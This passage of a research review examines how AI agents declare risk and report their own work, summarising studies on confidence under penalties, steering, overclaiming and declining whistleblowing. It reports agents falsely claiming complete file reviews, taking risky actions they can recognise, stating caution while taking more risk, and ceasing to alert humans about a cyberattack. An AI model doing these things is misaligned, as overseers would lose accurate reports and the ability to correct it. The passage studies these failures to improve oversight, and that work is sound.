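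Their experiments also show that a reward for one kind of prompt can change behavior on another. To get the model to consider harmful interpretations before answering safely, they rewarded both harmful reasoning and safe answers on harmful prompts. When they applied one combined reward to the whole response, harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and the answers there became less helpful. Training became stable when they applied each reward only to the part of the response it scored. Penalties for missed risks on dangerous actions might similarly make an agent declare more risk on routine ones, even if no routine action incurs a penalty.

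### Penalties written in a prompt

Everything so far concerns training or selection. A developer may instead describe a penalty in the prompt and expect the model to work out the best response, but the evidence that models do this is much weaker.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models questions that they could answer or skip. A right answer earned 1 point, a skipped question 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the prompt. As with a yes-or-no flag, the penalty sets the minimum confidence at which answering is worthwhile, which is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. But the models almost never skipped a question, whatever the penalty. The table shows results for four of them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more. The researchers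 scaled the scores to make them comparable across penalties.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score | Score if software applied the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |

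GPT-5 nano could have avoided nearly all of its loss by following its stated confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

Stated confidence also stayed about the same, so a large penalty in the prompt didn't make the models sound more cautious. This is limited evidence against the idea that any one-sided penalty will quickly produce blanket warnings. The penalty applied to wrong answers, not to overstated confidence, so the models had no direct reason to change their reports. Most of them are also small or inexpensive models from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

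In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success, but every model's estimates were too high.

The two results are compatible because the stakes were very different. When success earns $1 and failure loses $1, a model should accept any contract it thinks it has more than a 50% chance of completing, so an overconfident model can accept nearly everything and still act consistently with its own estimates. Wang and colleagues also found that models' decisions mostly matched their stated confidence when the penalty was 5 or less. The mismatch appeared when the penalty was large enough that models should have skipped questions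 they thought they would probably get right.

Barkan and colleagues also let the models see how their earlier contracts had turned out. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started by accepting far too many, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half. Its stated chances of success fell much less. GPT-4.1 barely changed its decisions or estimates, and made roughly no profit. After eight contracts, every model still predicted it would succeed more than half the time.

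An overseer who watched only Claude's declarations would have missed most of what it learned from its losses. Similarly, an agent that has just caused harm might choose its actions more carefully while declaring almost the same risks as before.

Declarations can also drift during a long task even when there is no penalty. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after each step of a software repair. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. A recalibration based on early declarations may therefore be wrong by the end of a session.

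### Recognizing a risk and acting anyway

So far the reports have been about answers and tasks. Tang and colleagues tested agents on risky actions in 328 simulated scenarios, such as deleting a user's files to free up disk space without checking whether they matter. They ran three tests on each scenario:

| Test | Share passed |
|---|---|
| recognizing the risk in a short, general description | over 98% |
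| recognizing it in the full record of a session | 60% to 88% |
| avoiding the risky action as the agent in that session | 5% to 26% |

The researchers built the scenarios from sessions in which an agent had already acted dangerously, and a pass required the highest safety grade from a language model judge, so the last row doesn't mean that agents take risks in most of their work. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025. But within the same set of scenarios, agents often took actions whose risks they could identify when asked.

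The middle row is the closest to self-declaration, because an agent has to rate a specific command mid-session. The same models did better with general descriptions, so it might help to have an agent describe its action in general terms before rating it. Tang and colleagues used this idea in a separate checker, built from the same model as the agent, which reviewed each proposed action. The checker raised the share of scenarios that GPT-4o handled safely from 9% to 72%. Adding safety guidelines to the agent's prompt instead raised it to 54%, so agents can respond to a prompt that describes what to avoid, even though the models in the penalty study largely ignored a numeric penalty.

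In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such gaps inside four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. They then measured how the model described its attitude to risk in questionnaires and how much risk it took in two simple gambling games.

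Patterns based on descriptions of risk-taking people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed behavior in none. Patterns based on the model's own choices in a game changed behavior in all 16 tests but affected the answers only weakly. Patterns based on direct instructions to take or avoid risk seemed to change both, but only 32% of their effect on behavior remained after the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a general preference for larger quantities.

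Combining two patterns with opposite aims could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risk, or the reverse. This worked for 69% to 89% of combinations, depending on the model.

The result comes from steering rather than training, and from a questionnaire about attitudes, which is quite different from a declaration about one command. Still, it suggests that a penalty on declarations could change what an agent reports without making its actions safer. A developer who trains an agent with such a penalty should measure the harm it does as well as the accuracy of its reports.

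A smaller result is consistent with this. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) paired copies of Llama 3.3 70B in a game where both partners shared the outcome of a risky choice. How the agents divided credit and blame was almost unrelated to how much weight they gave their partner's interests, whereas the two were related in human players.

### Overstated work and missing reports

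Agents also report on work they have finished, and they tend to make it look better than it was. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models by having them review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and comparing each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. All the files fitted within each model's memory limit, and the prompts did not pressure the models to mislead.

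In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, even though seeing a single line counted as opening a file. These incomplete reviews ended in one of three ways:

| What the agent reported | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| falsely claimed a complete review | 53% |
| did not mention the gap | 28% |
| admitted that the review was incomplete | 20% |

Agents that made false claims missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. More capable models within a family weren't more honest about gaps in their reviews. Agents opened more files when they were required to delegate parts of the work, but at least 83% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

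Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward convincing reports because the grader can't see whether the agent did the work, though their experiment doesn't test this. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Three GPT-5.6 models released afterwards still gave misleading reports in 94% of the reviews they left incomplete.

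An agent that has learned to make its work look successful might carry that habit into its risk declarations and understate the risk, which is the opposite of crying wolf. A one-sided penalty could then make the reports more accurate for a while before pushing them too high. A developer who stopped the experiment early might conclude that the penalty worked.

Reporting can also decline during training when nothing rewards it. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as a team of up to nine agents, all rewarded for the team's result. At ten points during training, the researchers put the agents in simulated situations where something was going wrong and they could tell a human outside the team.

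In one scenario, the agents had a chance to take control from a human committee, but none did. After 50 steps of training, at least one agent reported a concern to an independent inspector in every run. From step 100 onwards, this happened in at most 7% of runs. In another scenario, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. They kept refusing, but the share of runs in which anyone alerted the responsible humans fell from 77% at step 50 to 20% at step 100 and zero by step 186. Until step 180, at least one agent still considered raising the alarm in at least 97% of runs.

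Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they didn't run a comparison that could show this. If they are right, an agent rewarded only for finishing tasks may gradually stop warning anyone. A penalty for missed warnings would at least give it an incentive to keep warning people.

The third situation doesn't fit that explanation so well. The agents were engineers under pressure to sign a false safety report. At least 99% refused to sign throughout. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68% at step 50 to about 37% around step 170. That share then rose back to 68% by step 190 and ended at 53%, although training still didn't reward reporting.
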